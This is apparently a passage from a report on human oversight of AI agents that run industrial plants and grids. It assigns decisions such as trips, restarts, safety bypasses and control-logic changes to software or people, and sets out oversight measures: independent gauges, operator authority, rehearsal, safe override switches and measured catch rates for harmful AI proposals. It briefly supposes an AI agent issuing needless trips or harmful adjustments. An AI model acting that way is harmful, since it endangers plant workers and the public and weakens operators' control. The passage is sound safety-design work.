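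| Emergency trip | Seconds to minutes | Lost production and a risky restart | Smoke, noise or a leak that no sensor shows | SIS automatically; operators can also trigger it |
| Restart after a trip | Hours | Possible fire, release or damage | What caused the trip, and who is near the equipment | Person approves; software can run the steps |
| Bypassing a safety function | Usually hours | Hidden until the plant needs the protection | Why the work is necessary | Person approves, with an automatic expiry |
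| Changing control logic or the AI's limits | Days | Thousands of bad adjustments | Planned changes to the plant | Engineer approves, and a second one checks |
| Shedding load from a grid | Seconds, or up to hours | Blackout if too late, needless cuts if too early | Hospitals and events in the area | Automatic in a collapse; people when there is time |
| Isolating a network during an attack | Minutes | May blind operators or stop a process | Which links the process needs | Software for links the plant can lose; a person for the rest |
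| Responding to a fault outside the AI's tests | Varies | Unpredictable | Often a lot | Person if there is time, otherwise a safe shutdown |

Trimming is the clearest case for automation, and plants have already automated it. The boundary between the first two rows and the last can shift as a process changes, so the triggers outside the AI matter.

ONR's principle that an operator can start protection but can't cancel it suits AI equally well. An AI agent might be allowed to request a trip without approval, because a mistake would normally lead to a safe state, but it should never be able to cancel one. False trips can still be dangerous because people often make mistakes during startups, so an agent that tripped the plant every week could create more danger than it prevented. Attackers could also provoke trips on purpose. Counting the agent's trips and withdrawing its permission after a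 few unnecessary ones would limit both problems.

Before a restart, the person's main job is to find out why the plant stopped, not just to approve the restart. In the Triton attack, staff restarted the plant after the first shutdown without finding the intruders. The approver needs the power to keep the plant shut down until the cause is known, which can be hard to do when every hour of downtime costs money. Once someone has decided to restart, software can run the sequence with fewer mistakes than a tired crew.

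A bypass of the SIS needs an expiry time. In the accident calculation, losing the SIS raised the accident rate for a watched AI a hundredfold, to 0.105 a year, and a bypass has the same effect while it lasts. An eight-hour bypass adds about 0.0001 expected accidents, or a tenth of a normal year's risk. A bypass left on by mistake for a month adds about 0.009, more than eight years' worth. A person should judge whether the work justifies the bypass, but a timer is a more reliable way to end it.

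CISA and ASD's ACSC seem to accept that AI may sometimes update control logic directly, provided that thresholds or other sensors bring in a person. A stricter rule that a person must approve every update would cause little disruption, because engineers usually have days to consider one. Approval matters because an update may affect every later adjustment. Leaving a PLC's physical key in the "run" position would help enforce the rule.

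Who should decide to shed load depends on how fast a failure develops. Operators had time to order it before the 2003 blackout but didn't know they needed to, while nobody could have ordered it in time during the Iberian collapse. A grid therefore needs both automatic equipment and people who can act early enough to avoid triggering it.

The same applies to isolating networks, where security software can cut links that engineers have approved in advance for disconnection. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, AI that works solely on cybersecurity falls outside the high-risk class. But the example in the guidelines only sends alerts, while software that wrongly disconnected a running controller could endanger people.

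### What makes oversight real

An approver or supervisor adds protection only if they can tell when the AI is wrong and act on it. To do that, they need independent measurements, authority, practice and an override that is itself safe.

CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training operators to check an AI's output against other evidence, including vibration, temperature, voltage and their own senses. At the tank, a cheap float gauge with no network connection could be more useful than a better dashboard, but the operator has to look at it routinely. If people consult the gauge only when the AI raises an alarm, they won't check it when a sensor drifts and the AI treats the readings as correct.

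Operators need more than a stop button to have real authority. ONR wants training to emphasise decision-making because operators feel pressure when a rare safety action can have a large commercial cost. A company could promise not to discipline anyone for an honest but unnecessary stop, and its managers would have to keep that promise even when the stop was expensive.

Operators also need enough time for each request. If one person supervises six units and a power dip disturbs all of them, six requests may arrive together. At ten minutes each, the last one waits 50 minutes. A company that uses AI to widen each operator's responsibilities should calculate this wait for its worst hour, since staffing will look adequate on an average day.

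Operators need practice because skills fade when people mostly watch. European nuclear regulators expect any operator action within the first 30 minutes to have a clear written procedure that crews regularly rehearse in a full simulator. An AI-run plant could apply the same rule to every fallback that relies on a person. If nobody has rehearsed a manual fallback this year, the safety calculation should not count it as a safeguard.

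The override should be hard for an intruder to use and should do little damage if one succeeds. A physical switch in the control room is harder for an intruder to use than a login. The switch should return the process to conventional control with its limits and interlocks still active, because full manual mode can turn off protections that an intruder would want disabled. It also matters what the "stop button" in Article 14 stops, because stopping the AI leaves the plant running under other controls, while stopping the plant starts a shutdown. Operators need separate switches for the two, labeled so that nobody could confuse them in an emergency.

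Companies can also measure how well their oversight works, which would help with the lack of a standard for "effective" oversight. In a simulator, trainers could mix harmful proposals with good ones and record how many of the harmful ones operators catch and how long they take. If 20 operators each faced five harmful proposals and together caught 90 of the 100, the true rate would probably be between about 83% and 94%, assuming the operators were similarly skilled. The plant could use the measured rate in the formula instead of the students' 57%, and compare the time its operators took with the time the process allows.
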